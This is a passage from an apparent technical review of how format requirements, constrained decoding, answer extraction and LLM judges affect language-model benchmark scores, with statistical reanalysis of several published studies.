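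GPT-4o-mini's score also fell with the same JSON format, from 62.3% to 34.3%, but for a different reason. None of its replies hit the token limit, and setting the limit to 8,192 tokens made almost no difference.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

Tam and colleagues concluded in 2024 that format restrictions harm reasoning, and that stricter ones generally do more harm. They tested each model with nine variants of the prompt. Their GSM8K results for JSON with prescribed fields contain both kinds of loss. The last column below is a calculation of what each model would score if its readable replies were as accurate as its ordinary text and the rest scored zero:

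| Model | Ordinary text | JSON | Unreadable JSON | Expected from unreadable replies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.03% | 89.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.1% | 34.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% | 57.7% |

Unreadable replies could account for 52 of the 63 points Claude 3 Haiku lost and 17 of the 26 Llama lost. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points even though the program could read almost all its replies. When Tam and colleagues asked for JSON without prescribing the fields, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about as well as with ordinary text, while Llama still lost about 10 points.

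The order of the fields also mattered. Another task was to join the last letters of four names. In JSON mode, a setting that makes the provider's software return JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every reply to this task, so it had to answer before it had worked anything out.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, published in November 2024 for .txt, the company behind Outlines, a library that makes models follow a fixed format. Kurt's main objection was that the text and JSON-mode prompts did not match. The text prompt spelled out the form of the answer, whereas the JSON-mode prompt told Llama 3 8B to use "the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. When Kurt reran the tests with better prompts, Llama scored 78% on GSM8K with an enforced format and 77% without one. On the letter task, it scored 77% with an enforced format and 73% without one.

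The evidence for Kurt's conclusion that structured output improves performance is weak. The letter task has 150 questions, so a 4-point gap is a net gain of six questions, which is statistically significant only if no question went from right to wrong. The enforced format also required exactly four letters, which ruled out some wrong answers. The rerun does show that a large loss was not inevitable, even for this model.

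### What constrained decoding changes

Outlines uses constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, Outlines works out which tokens could continue a valid reply, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the probabilities of the valid tokens to add up to 1. If the reply has to start with a brace, the model cannot open with a code fence. This prevents most unreadable replies, except those that hit the token limit. The model can still put a wrong answer in the right field.

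Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the method cannot lower accuracy under certain conditions. If Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t of the correct answer, then

P(correct answer with constraint) = P(correct answer without it) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by their product cannot reduce the probability. Suppose a model opens with a code fence 60% of the time and with a brace 40% of the time, and always gives the correct answer after a brace. Blocking the fence raises the chance of a readable, correct reply from 40% to 100%.

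The proof assumes that the constraint allows the correct answer and that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. It does not cover constraints that apply while the model is still reasoning. It also counts a correct answer as wrong if the extraction program can't read it. If the fenced replies were also correct, an extraction program that removed the fences would raise the score as much as the constraint does.

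In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, six Qwen models reasoned freely about the letter task before a larger model put the answer into JSON. Constraining this last step to exactly four letters, as in Kurt's test, raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points. They found that such limits on the content of the answer helped more consistently than limits on its form alone.

One result in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) seems to contradict the proof. Ray had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into JSON calendar entries. Every entry was valid JSON with or without constrained decoding, but constrained decoding lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. Since the unconstrained entries were already valid, a decoder that allowed every valid entry would have had nothing to block. Probably either the decoder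 enforced something narrower, such as a particular spacing or order of fields, or the two prompts differed.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. Six open models answered mathematics, science and logic questions in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The averages were:

| Condition | Replies in valid format | Accuracy |
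|---|---|---|
| No format requested | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Lee and colleagues found that requesting the format lowered scores by 4.2 points and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. They gave credit for correct answers in an invalid format, so most of the loss reflects worse answers. The loss mostly disappeared when the models reasoned privately first, or answered freely and converted the answer to the format in a second step.

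Three recent commercial models showed no average loss from the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 2.5 each. On MATH-500, however, GPT-5.4-nano lost 2.7 points when XML was merely requested and 59.4 when the decoder enforced it. Under enforcement, the model often filled the answer field with placeholder text and never did the calculation.

Haiku gained slightly in Lee and colleagues' experiment but lost a lot in Fan's, which used a very different form. Lee and colleagues' form had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, with room for 8,192 tokens. With a similarly short form in Fan's experiment, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning in the same set of tests. GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0% step by step, 58.3% with the short form and 36.3% with the long one. The length and complexity of the form seem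 to matter more than the JSON syntax. A form with no reasoning field can lower scores even more. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with an answer-only form and 58.7% with the short one.

Evidence on stronger models is less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 initially did as well with Fan's long form as without it, but later reruns with that form gave 60% and 63%, down from 93%, while scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, but since only one format was affected, the model may still be sensitive to format. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% on 133 AIME problems with ordinary reasoning and 91.0% with JSON. Ten problems changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, which gives p = 0.092.

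### When a model marks the answers

The scoring method can also exaggerate how much scores depend on the prompt, as the ARC-Challenge results for Gemma-2-9B showed. In that study, Hua and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each written answer matched the key. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Their prompt templates varied the wording of the instructions and the labels of the options, among other things.

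The judge also made the ranking of the models more consistent. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that the models finish in the same order with every template, while 0 means that their order with one template says nothing about their order with another:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
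| GPQA | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Much of this improvement has little to do with extraction. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA), conventional scoring used the probabilities of the options, so there was nothing to extract. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the conventional score counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". MATH was the only benchmark where both methods checked written answers for correctness, and their rankings there were about equally consistent.

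Lee and colleagues measured extraction failures more cleanly by marking MATH-500 answers in two ways. When a program marked them, the required formats lowered scores by an average of 10.1 points. When GPT-5.4-nano judged them, the loss was 6.6 points, so about a third of the original loss came from the program's marking. The program missed a correct answer in 3.3% of free-form replies and 10.5% of Markdown replies.

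Scores still depend partly on the prompt even with better marking. When Romanou and colleagues asked models to write out the letter of the answer, typos in the questions still lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2 points, although this was a single run.

A judge also makes errors, and these can hide real differences between formats, so a smaller spread in scores doesn't prove that the marking is better. For example, a judge that accepted every reply would give every template a score of 100%, with no spread.

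Hua and colleagues had three people mark 600 replies per benchmark and compared the majority verdicts with the judge's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was about 0.98 or higher on four benchmarks, 0.86 on MATH and 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the human markers also disagreed more often with one another.

The choice of judge mattered little for most models on ARC-Challenge. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash. The standard deviation of its scores across templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them, so the judge probably caused most of the larger spread. For code, a judge should at most locate the program in the reply, because the tests can check whether the program works.

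### Separating unreadable replies from wrong answers

Researchers should report the number of unreadable replies with every score, which is easy because the extraction program already identifies them. Suppose a model solves 140 HumanEval problems with free-form code and 128 with JSON. If 14 of the JSON replies were unreadable, extraction failures could explain the whole 12-problem drop. If all 164 were readable, worse code or escaping errors are more likely causes. Researchers should also report how many replies hit the token limit.

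Replies can become easier to parse while the answers get worse. Ray also tested three small models on 3,000 short problems in total, first asking for JSON and then enforcing a form with only an answer field. The share of valid replies rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. When only correct answers in valid JSON counted, the score fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because the increase in valid replies nearly offset the drop in correct answers.

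Rescoring the saved replies with a more lenient extraction program is safer than dividing accuracy by the share of replies that could be parsed, because the unreadable replies may come from harder questions. Kurt rescored one file of Llama 3 8B's replies to the letter task from the study by Tam and colleagues. The score was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the study's model-based reader and 61% with a few looser patterns. The replies were identical, so the 26-point range came entirely from how the answers were extracted.

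Kurt wrote the looser patterns after seeing which replies had failed, so they may work less well on new replies. A fairer method is to develop the looser rules on one set of replies and apply them to another, using the same rules for every format. For code, the rules can remove code fences and repair escaping, but they should not correct the program itself. If other software needs the answer in strict JSON, the strict score matters too, because an unreadable reply is a failure there.

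Someone also has to read a sample of the failures from each format. A model that scores 85% on HumanEval fails about 25 problems, few enough to read all of them. On a larger benchmark, reading 20 randomly chosen failures would reveal a common problem but could miss a rare one. Even if the program misread none of the 20, misread replies could still make up as much as 14% of all failures, at 95% confidence.

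Some replies marked correct are also worth reading. In one MATH-500 reply that Lee and colleagues examined, the final answer was 1 and the correct answer was −2. The program gave full marks to the reply, which had mentioned −2 earlier.

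## Why the best format changes with the task and the model

When Tam and colleagues required JSON on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost almost nothing. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one choice depends on another choice, on the task or on the model.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a tester tries two formats on an arithmetic benchmark and a coding benchmark, with these results:

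| | Format A | Format B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 80% | 74% | +6 points |
| Code | 70% | 76% | −6 points |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

The format changes scores by 6 points on both benchmarks, but in opposite directions, so the averages show no difference. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 6 − (−6), or 12 points.

An interaction is harder to measure than a single format effect because it is the difference between two such effects and combines their errors. With 164 questions per benchmark and 10% of answers flipping, each effect has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the interaction has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single format effect takes twice as many questions on each benchmark.

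A format effect that is significant for one model but not for another is not enough to show that the effect depends on the model, though it is often read that way. Suppose a format raises one model's score by 5 points and another's by 3, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the first gain is significant, but the difference between the gains is 2 points with a standard error of 3.5, so there is no good evidence that the models respond differently.

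### Four layouts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, gave four OpenAI models the same prompts as plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. Each prompt contained a persona, instructions, examples, a description of the output and the question. The table compares GPT-3.5 Turbo with an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, both from 2023:

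| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, best | GPT-3.5 Turbo, worst | GPT-4 Turbo, best | GPT-4 Turbo, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | JSON, 59.7% | Markdown, 50.0% | Markdown, 81.3% | JSON, 73.9% |
| NER Finance (finding names in financial text) | Plain text, 37.2% | YAML, 24.6% | YAML, 53.8% | Plain text, 49.4% |
| FIND (working out a function from examples) | Plain text, 15.9% | Markdown, 5.2% | Markdown, 20.7% | Plain text, 20.1% |
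| HumanEval | JSON, 59.8% | Plain text, 40.2% | Markdown and JSON, 86.6% | Plain text, 82.9% |

On the first three tasks, the best layout for GPT-3.5 Turbo was the worst for GPT-4 Turbo, and vice versa. On MMLU, switching from Markdown to JSON raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 9.7 points and lowered GPT-4 Turbo's by 7.3, a difference of 17 points between the two changes. This result is hard to attribute to chance, since the test had about 14,000 questions. On FIND, GPT-4 Turbo's scores were all within 0.6 points, so the ranking of layouts for that model means little.

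The best layout also changed with the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with JSON on MMLU and HumanEval but with plain text on the other two tasks. On HumanEval, it solved 32 more problems with its best layout than with its worst, while the difference for GPT-4 Turbo was six.

The paper's summary reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance varied by up to 40% on code translation, but the results tables contain no such difference. The paper scores translation with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of an output matches a reference translation. GPT-3.5 Turbo's largest range was from 66.5 to 78.4 BLEU points when it translated Java into C#, a relative increase of 18%. The paper does illustrate a 42% increase, but on multiple-choice questions about international law. BLEU points are also not pass rates, because a translation can closely resemble the reference and still fail to run.

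An older GPT-4 model had an even larger range on HumanEval, scoring 76.2% with plain text and 22.0% with JSON. He et al. read the replies and found that, with JSON, the model usually wrote out its reasoning but stopped before writing the code. The low JSON score therefore reflects unfinished replies more than faulty programs. Excluding JSON, the model's range was 8 points.

Some of the prompts also differed in content. In the printed NER Finance prompts, the YAML version lacks the sample answer and the instruction for text without names that the other three versions include. YAML was the worst format for GPT-3.5 Turbo on this task and the best for GPT-4 Turbo. The weaker model may have needed the missing lines more, which would partly explain the reversal.

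He et al. conclude that larger models are more robust to layout. They measure robustness by dividing the average deviation between layouts by the model's average score, which favours models with higher scores. An average deviation of 3 points gives 0.060 for a model that averages 50%, but 0.035 for one that averages 85%. The raw HumanEval ranges still support their conclusion for GPT-4 Turbo.

### When the specification is complete

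The effects of information and layout are easier to separate when an experiment varies both. Kato and Kato (2026), in *Which Algorithm Specification Formats Help Language Models Implement Machine Learning Algorithms?*, had three models write 4,020 programs from descriptions of five machine learning tasks. The descriptions came in seven formats: prose, pseudocode in LaTeX, pseudocode as it looks when copied from a PDF, Markdown fields, YAML, JSON and Python code stubs. Hidden tests checked details such as tie-breaking, array shapes and how the programs handled invalid input.

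Details are easy to leave out of a specification. For example, a program that classifies an item by a vote among its nearest neighbours needs a rule for ties. If the specification doesn't give one, the model has to choose one, and a format that makes one choice more likely will appear to work better.

The effect of format depended on both the information in the prompt and the model. When the specifications gave only the core information, LaTeX pseudocode had the largest average advantage, with YAML and prose close behind. When they gave complete information, GPT-5.4 mini showed no differences between formats in matched comparisons, but two much smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, still showed differences. Code stubs did not consistently help, even though they specify the function's signature.

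The result fits the idea that a strong model can use a complete description in any reasonable layout. But there were only five tasks, and even thousands of programs for them are little evidence of how the formats would compare on other tasks. GPT-5.4 mini may also have scored too close to 100% for the format to make a difference.

*SpecFirst* (2026) gives some further evidence that the content of a specification matters more than its form. An agent built on GPT-5.4-mini had to write a specification before it wrote any code. Its average pass rate on 50 tasks was 55.9% without this step, 60.7% when it chose its own structure and 61.7% when it had to use a formal template of requirements and scenarios. Specifications with a heading for each topic did better than either. All three kinds of specification raised the pass rate by at least 4.8 points, while the formal template beat the free structure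 by only 1 point, which could easily be chance with 50 tasks.

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) also found larger format effects on smaller models, but the pattern is less regular than the paper suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated programs on a scale from 1 to 10. For the two models classed as frontier models, the gap between the best and worst specification formats was 0.17 points for Sonnet itself and 0.92 for GPT-5. For four smaller or cheaper models, it ranged from 0.83 for GPT-5-mini to 2.42, so GPT-5 was slightly more sensitive to format than GPT-5-mini. Small differences between these gaps mean little, because the ratings are one model's opinion of the code and the study had only 15 trials for Sonnet.

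### A code fence on small and large models

MBPP prompts usually show three solved problems, with each solution between a begin marker and a done marker. These markers belong to the evaluation program and are rare elsewhere, whereas Markdown code fences are common. Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, replaced the markers with a Python code fence and changed nothing else. They tested 14 versions of small diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a blank reply in a flexible order rather than strictly from left to right.

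The table groups the versions by size, excluding the parts that convert words to numbers and back, and gives the average gain from the fence:

| Size in parameters | Versions tested | MBPP, 500 problems | MBPP+, 378 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 billion | 2 | +3.7 points | +4.5 points |
| About 1.4 billion | 5 | +2.5 points | +2.5 points |
| About 3.6 billion | 2 | +2.2 points | +2.4 points |
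| 6.5 to 7 billion | 5 | +0.3 points | +0.8 points |

The average gain from the fence shrinks as the models get larger on both MBPP and MBPP+, though MBPP+ is a stricter version of MBPP and not an independent check. Xue and colleagues' claim that the gain "reverses for the largest models" is doubtful. On MBPP, three of the five largest versions still did better with the fence, and the other two lost 1.4 and 1.0 points. If 10% of answers flip, the standard error of each difference is 1.4 points, so neither loss is evidence of a real reversal.

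The gains also varied between versions of the same model. For the smallest model, the fence added 1.2 points after shorter training and 6.2 points after longer training. A comparison of one small and one large model could easily have shown the opposite trend.

### Twenty-seven prompts on HumanEval+

Most studies change one part of the prompt at a time, but real prompts often combine an answer format with a persona and an appeal to the importance of the task. Jadhav and colleagues therefore tested every combination of three answer formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. Each of five OpenAI models answered the 164 HumanEval+ problems once with each of the 27 prompts, for 22,140 replies in total. The baseline prompt had no required format, persona or urgency.

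| Model | Baseline | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% | 14.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% | 12.8 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% | 6.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% | 6.1 points |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% | 31.7 points |

Some differences between prompts are too large to be chance. Of the 27 prompts, GPT-4o scored highest with moderate urgency alone (87.8%) and lowest with JSON and a generic persona (75.0%). The problems it solved only with the first prompt outnumbered those it solved only with the second by 6.25 to 1 (the odds ratio), and McNemar's test gave p < 0.001. Because this compares the best prompt with the worst, the gap is a poor guide to the effect of a typical prompt change.

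Another comparison added an expert persona and moderate urgency to a JSON prompt. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 79.3% to 73.2%, or from 130 solved problems to 120, with an odds ratio of 2.25 and p = 0.076. The odds ratio and the net loss of ten imply that 18 problems went from solved to unsolved and 8 went the other way (18 − 8 = 10 and 18/8 = 2.25), so 26 results changed in total.

These counts also show that the researchers used the exact form of McNemar's test, which gives the reported p-value of 0.076. The formula printed in the paper gives (18 − 8)²/26 = 3.85, which corresponds to a p-value just under 0.050. The 6.1-point gap is therefore significant at the 0.05 level by the printed formula but not by the exact test.

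### How the baseline affects every interaction

Jadhav and colleagues' main claim is that combined requirements harm the GPT-4o models by more than their separate effects would predict. They first measure how much each requirement changes the score when added to the baseline alone. The sum of the baseline and the three changes is the additive prediction, and the interaction is the actual score minus that prediction:

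interaction = actual − (baseline + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect)

Each effect is the score with that requirement alone minus the baseline. Substituting these differences gives

interaction = actual − format alone − persona alone − urgency alone + 2 × baseline

The baseline therefore counts twice. If it is 1 point too low by chance, every interaction is 2 points too low.

The printed predictions make it possible to work out all of GPT-4o-mini's scores with a single requirement:

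| Prompt | Problems solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 121 | 73.8% |
| JSON only | 130 | 79.3% |
| XML only | 133 | 81.1% |
| Generic persona only | 115 | 70.1% |
| Expert persona only | 117 | 71.3% |
| Moderate urgency only | 135 | 82.3% |
| Extreme urgency only | 136 | 82.9% |

The model solved 120 problems when the prompt combined JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. The interaction is 120 − 130 − 117 − 135 + 2 × 121 = −20 problems, or −12.2 points. This is the largest interaction in the study, but the model solved only one fewer problem with the combined prompt than with the baseline.

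All eight prompts that combined a format, a persona and urgency had negative interactions on GPT-4o-mini, with an average of −7.6 points. These interactions share a baseline, so they are not eight separate pieces of evidence. If the model had solved six more problems with the baseline prompt, the average interaction would have been −0.3 points. GPT-4o's average was −4.2 points, and solving three or four more problems with the baseline prompt would have brought it to about zero.

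The combined prompts scored higher than the baseline on average. GPT-4o-mini averaged 78.4% across the eight combined prompts, 4.6 points above its baseline. Its highest score came from one of them (XML, expert persona and extreme urgency), and its lowest came from the generic persona alone. The negative interactions mean that combining requirements raised the score by less than the sum of their separate gains, not that it lowered the score.

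One possible reason is that the format instructions and the appeals to urgency fixed the same weakness. GPT-4o-mini scored between 70% and 74% with the three prompts that had neither, and between 79% and 83% with a format or urgency alone. In the three prompts with neither, the user's message apparently contained only the function's signature and docstring, and no request. Suppose the model fails 15 more problems because the message is so bare, and adding either kind of text lets it solve them. The additive prediction counts those 15 problems twice, so it is 15 problems too high even if the requirements do not interfere with each other. For GPT-4o, the prediction for some XML prompts was 94.5%, higher than any score in the study.

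JSON may still have interfered with the other requirements on GPT-4o-mini. In the reported averages, adding a persona, urgency or both raised the score from 73.8% to about 78.6% when no format was required. With JSON, the same additions lowered it from 79.3% to about 74.9%. The two effects differ by about 9 points. This comparison averages eight prompts on each side and counts the baseline only once, so chance affects it less than it affects the published interactions.

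How much chance matters depends on the error in each score. If every score has an independent chance error of s, an interaction has a standard error of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4) × s, or 2.8s. Averaging the eight interactions reduces this only to 2.4s, because they share the same baseline and single-requirement scores. If s is 1 point, an average of −7.6 is strong evidence that the scores depart from the additive prediction. If s is 2 points, the average is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Jadhav and colleagues ran each prompt once and reported no standard errors for the interactions. Running the baseline ten times would have made all the interactions more reliable with little extra computation.

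The average interactions for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 were +1.7 and +1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that sensitivity depends on a model's architecture and not its size. But the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families may differ in training data, training methods and general ability as well as architecture, and two families are too few to separate the effects of these differences. The GPT-4.1 models also started closer to 100%, which left less room for gains.

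### o3-mini's 59.8% baseline

The reasoning model o3-mini solved 98 of the 164 problems (60%) with the baseline prompt and between 77% and 92% with each of the other 26 prompts. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's hidden reasoning. They think a required format gives the model a template for its output, which complements the reasoning it has already done.

That account does not explain why a persona or urgency alone also raised the score by at least 17 points. Neither provides an output template. It seems unlikely that telling o3-mini to act as a developer would make it that much better at programming.

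Extraction failure is a more likely cause. If the bare prompt led o3-mini to return only the function body, or an explanation with code scattered through it, the extraction program could have missed correct solutions. For free-form replies, the program looked for a code fence and then for a function definition. For JSON replies, it tried to parse the object, then searched for the code field, repaired malformed JSON and finally treated the reply as plain text. A correct function could therefore have been more likely to be scored if it arrived in JSON.

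The program recorded which method it used for every reply, but the paper does not report how often extraction failed. Reading o3-mini's 66 failed baseline replies would probably show what caused the 31.7-point range. If most contain a working function, the range comes mainly from a fault in the scoring. Jadhav and colleagues were right to leave o3-mini out of their interaction analysis, though their stated reason was that its scores were too close to the ceiling.

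### Instructions to reason and worked examples

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before the answer. The prompt can contain an instruction such as "think step by step" or worked examples with the reasoning written out. Manik and Wang (2026) note in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* that both approaches substantially improved the arithmetic of earlier models. Writing down intermediate totals lets the model use each one in the next calculation.

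Current reasoning models usually reason without being asked, so an instruction to do so adds less. Manik and Wang tested seven open models at temperature 0 on the same 238 questions from each benchmark. On GSM8K, Gemma-4-E4B scored 79.0% both with and without the instruction. The larger Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 79.4% without it and 78.2% with it, a difference of three questions.

Worked examples had larger effects, in both directions. The table compares a plain prompt with one that adds examples and reasoning:

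| Benchmark | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, plain | With examples | Gemma-4-E4B, plain | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.4% | 68.1% | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| MATH, levels 1–3 | 69.3% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 69.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 94.5% | 93.7% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 61.8% | 68.1% | 66.4% | 71.4% |

On MATH, the examples lowered the larger model's score by 12.2 points and raised the smaller one's by 6.3. The larger model also lost 11.3 points on GSM8K but gained 6.3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. If 15% of answers flip, the standard error of each difference is about 2.5 points. The larger model's losses on MATH and GSM8K are therefore probably real, while the changes on ARC-Challenge could easily be due to chance.

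Part of the TruthfulQA gain may come from examples showing the model what kind of reply the scoring program accepts. The effect of following the answer format was clearer in a separate test by Manik and Wang on 500 ARC-Challenge questions. They compared two prompts that both asked for step-by-step reasoning. The first also told the models to output only the letter of the answer, while the second allowed up to four short steps and a final line with the answer. Across four models, average accuracy was 57.9% with the first prompt and 89.3% with the second.

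A different extraction program, applied to the same replies, gave 72.9% and 92.0%. This reduced the gain from 31.4 points to 19.1, so roughly two fifths of the original gain depended on the extraction program. Adding worked examples to the second prompt lowered accuracy to 82.3%, so the examples no longer helped once the models could reason and had been told how to present the answer.

A token limit probably distorted some of the results, as it had in Fan's experiment. Manik and Wang allowed 512 tokens for GSM8K. The program found no answer in at least 95.8% of Phi-4-Reasoning's replies, and the model's accuracy was between 0.8% and 4.2%. Accuracy rose to between 44.5% and 50.8% under a more lenient reading of the same text. The replies averaged about 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens, so most probably hit the limit before the model reached its answer. Manik and Wang instead describe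 the result as a failure to follow the required interface.

### Examples for code

A worked example for a coding problem can show the model an unfamiliar language, the required answer format, or additional facts about the function. How much it helps depends on which of these the model lacks.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested the first possibility by giving GPT-5.4 and four other models 80 programming problems to solve in five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Every prompt included documentation for the language, and in half of the runs compared here, the prompts also included three solved examples.

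The examples made no significant difference (p = 0.505). Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 points, but their table implies 0.25 points. The five models solved 31 problems in 2,000 attempts with examples and 26 in 2,000 without. Most of that gain came from GPT-5.4, which solved seven problems with examples and two without in Befunge-98, a language whose programs run in different directions across a grid.

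In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved all 80 problems with or without examples, so examples could not raise their scores. In the strange languages, most problems were too hard for any prompt to help. The results therefore don't show how useful examples are for problems of intermediate difficulty. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 workshop paper by Michael Wang, Saraswathy Amjith and colleagues in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. Pyth is derived from Python, so the models could build on a language they already knew.

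Examples can also help by giving the model more information about the task. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral on 221 Python functions from real projects. It tried all 32 combinations of five additions to the prompt: two examples, an instruction to think step by step, a persona, the function's signature and a list of available packages. Each example gave an input and its output rather than a complete solution, and one of the two covered an unusual case.

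Adding only the examples or only the signature significantly improved correctness. Combining several additions did not bring significantly better results, and most combinations made no significant difference. Khojah and colleagues suggest that the useful additions worked by showing what types of data the function takes and returns. HumanEval prompts already contain this information about the task. Only 33 of the 221 functions were self-contained, so their descriptions probably left out more than a typical HumanEval docstring does. A gain from examples on these functions is therefore weak evidence that adding examples would help on HumanEval.

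### What could explain the differences

Missing information is the explanation with the best experimental support, because researchers have varied it directly. Kato and Kato found that completing the specification removed the format differences for GPT-5.4 mini. Khojah and colleagues found that facts about inputs and outputs helped more reliably than personas or instructions to reason. But missing information cannot explain every effect. The two small models in Kato and Kato's study still did better with some formats than with others when the specification was complete, and Sclar and colleagues found large effects when only separators and spacing changed.

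Some of the differences probably also come from how hard the answer is to write in each format. Code needs escaping in JSON but can mostly stay as it is between XML tags. In the factorial study, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4% with JSON and 82.0% with XML, and GPT-4o scored 81.0% and 86.0%, with each score averaged over nine prompts. For GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, the two formats were within 1 point of each other. These results are consistent with escaping mainly hurting the weaker models. Without counts of extraction failures, however, the lower JSON scores could come from broken escaping, worse programs, or both.

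Training in following instructions might reduce both problems. Jadhav and colleagues point out that OpenAI specifically improved instruction following in GPT-4.1, and He and colleagues offer a similar explanation for GPT-4 Turbo. But the newer models were also better at the tasks in both cases, so we can't separate the effect of instruction training from that of task ability by comparing finished models. A clearer test would be to give copies of one base model different amounts of instruction training and measure the format effect in each.

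Training data is the explanation with the least direct evidence. Greater familiarity with Markdown fences could explain why the fence helped on MBPP. But Xue and colleagues trained their four dQwen3.5 models on the same data mixture, and the average MBPP gain ranged from 3.7 points for the smallest to 0.5 for the largest. Familiarity alone would not produce that difference, unless larger models need less practice with an unusual format. Outsiders cannot check this explanation for the OpenAI models because the company does not disclose their training data.

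## Comparing many formats and reporting the best

Many format studies report the gap between the best and worst formats they tried. The Format Sensitivity Index measures this gap across five wrappers, and the factorial study on HumanEval+ reports it across 27 prompts. The gap grows with the number of formats even if all of them are equally good, because each extra score could be a new high or low.

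### How the range grows

Suppose n formats are equally good, and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The expected range is then σ times a number d₂, which depends only on n. SAS, a maker of statistical software, gives the formula:

d₂(n) = ∫ [1 − Φ(x)ⁿ − (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ] dx

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below x. A point x lies inside the range unless all n values fall below it, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, or all fall above it, which has probability (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ. Integrating the probability that x lies inside the range over all x gives the range's expected length.

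The table takes its d₂ values from Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*. The best score's lead over the average is half the range because normal errors are symmetric.

| Formats tried | Expected range | Range if σ is 1.5 points | Best score's lead over the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1σ | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 2.3σ | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 3.1σ | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
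| 27 | 4.0σ | 6.0 points | 3.0 points |

In the study by Jadhav and colleagues, scores across the 27 prompts ranged over 6.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 6.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. If all the prompts were equally good, a standard error of 1.5 points per prompt would still produce an average range of about 6 points. The range would also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1 point (0.7 times the standard error), so neither result would be surprising.

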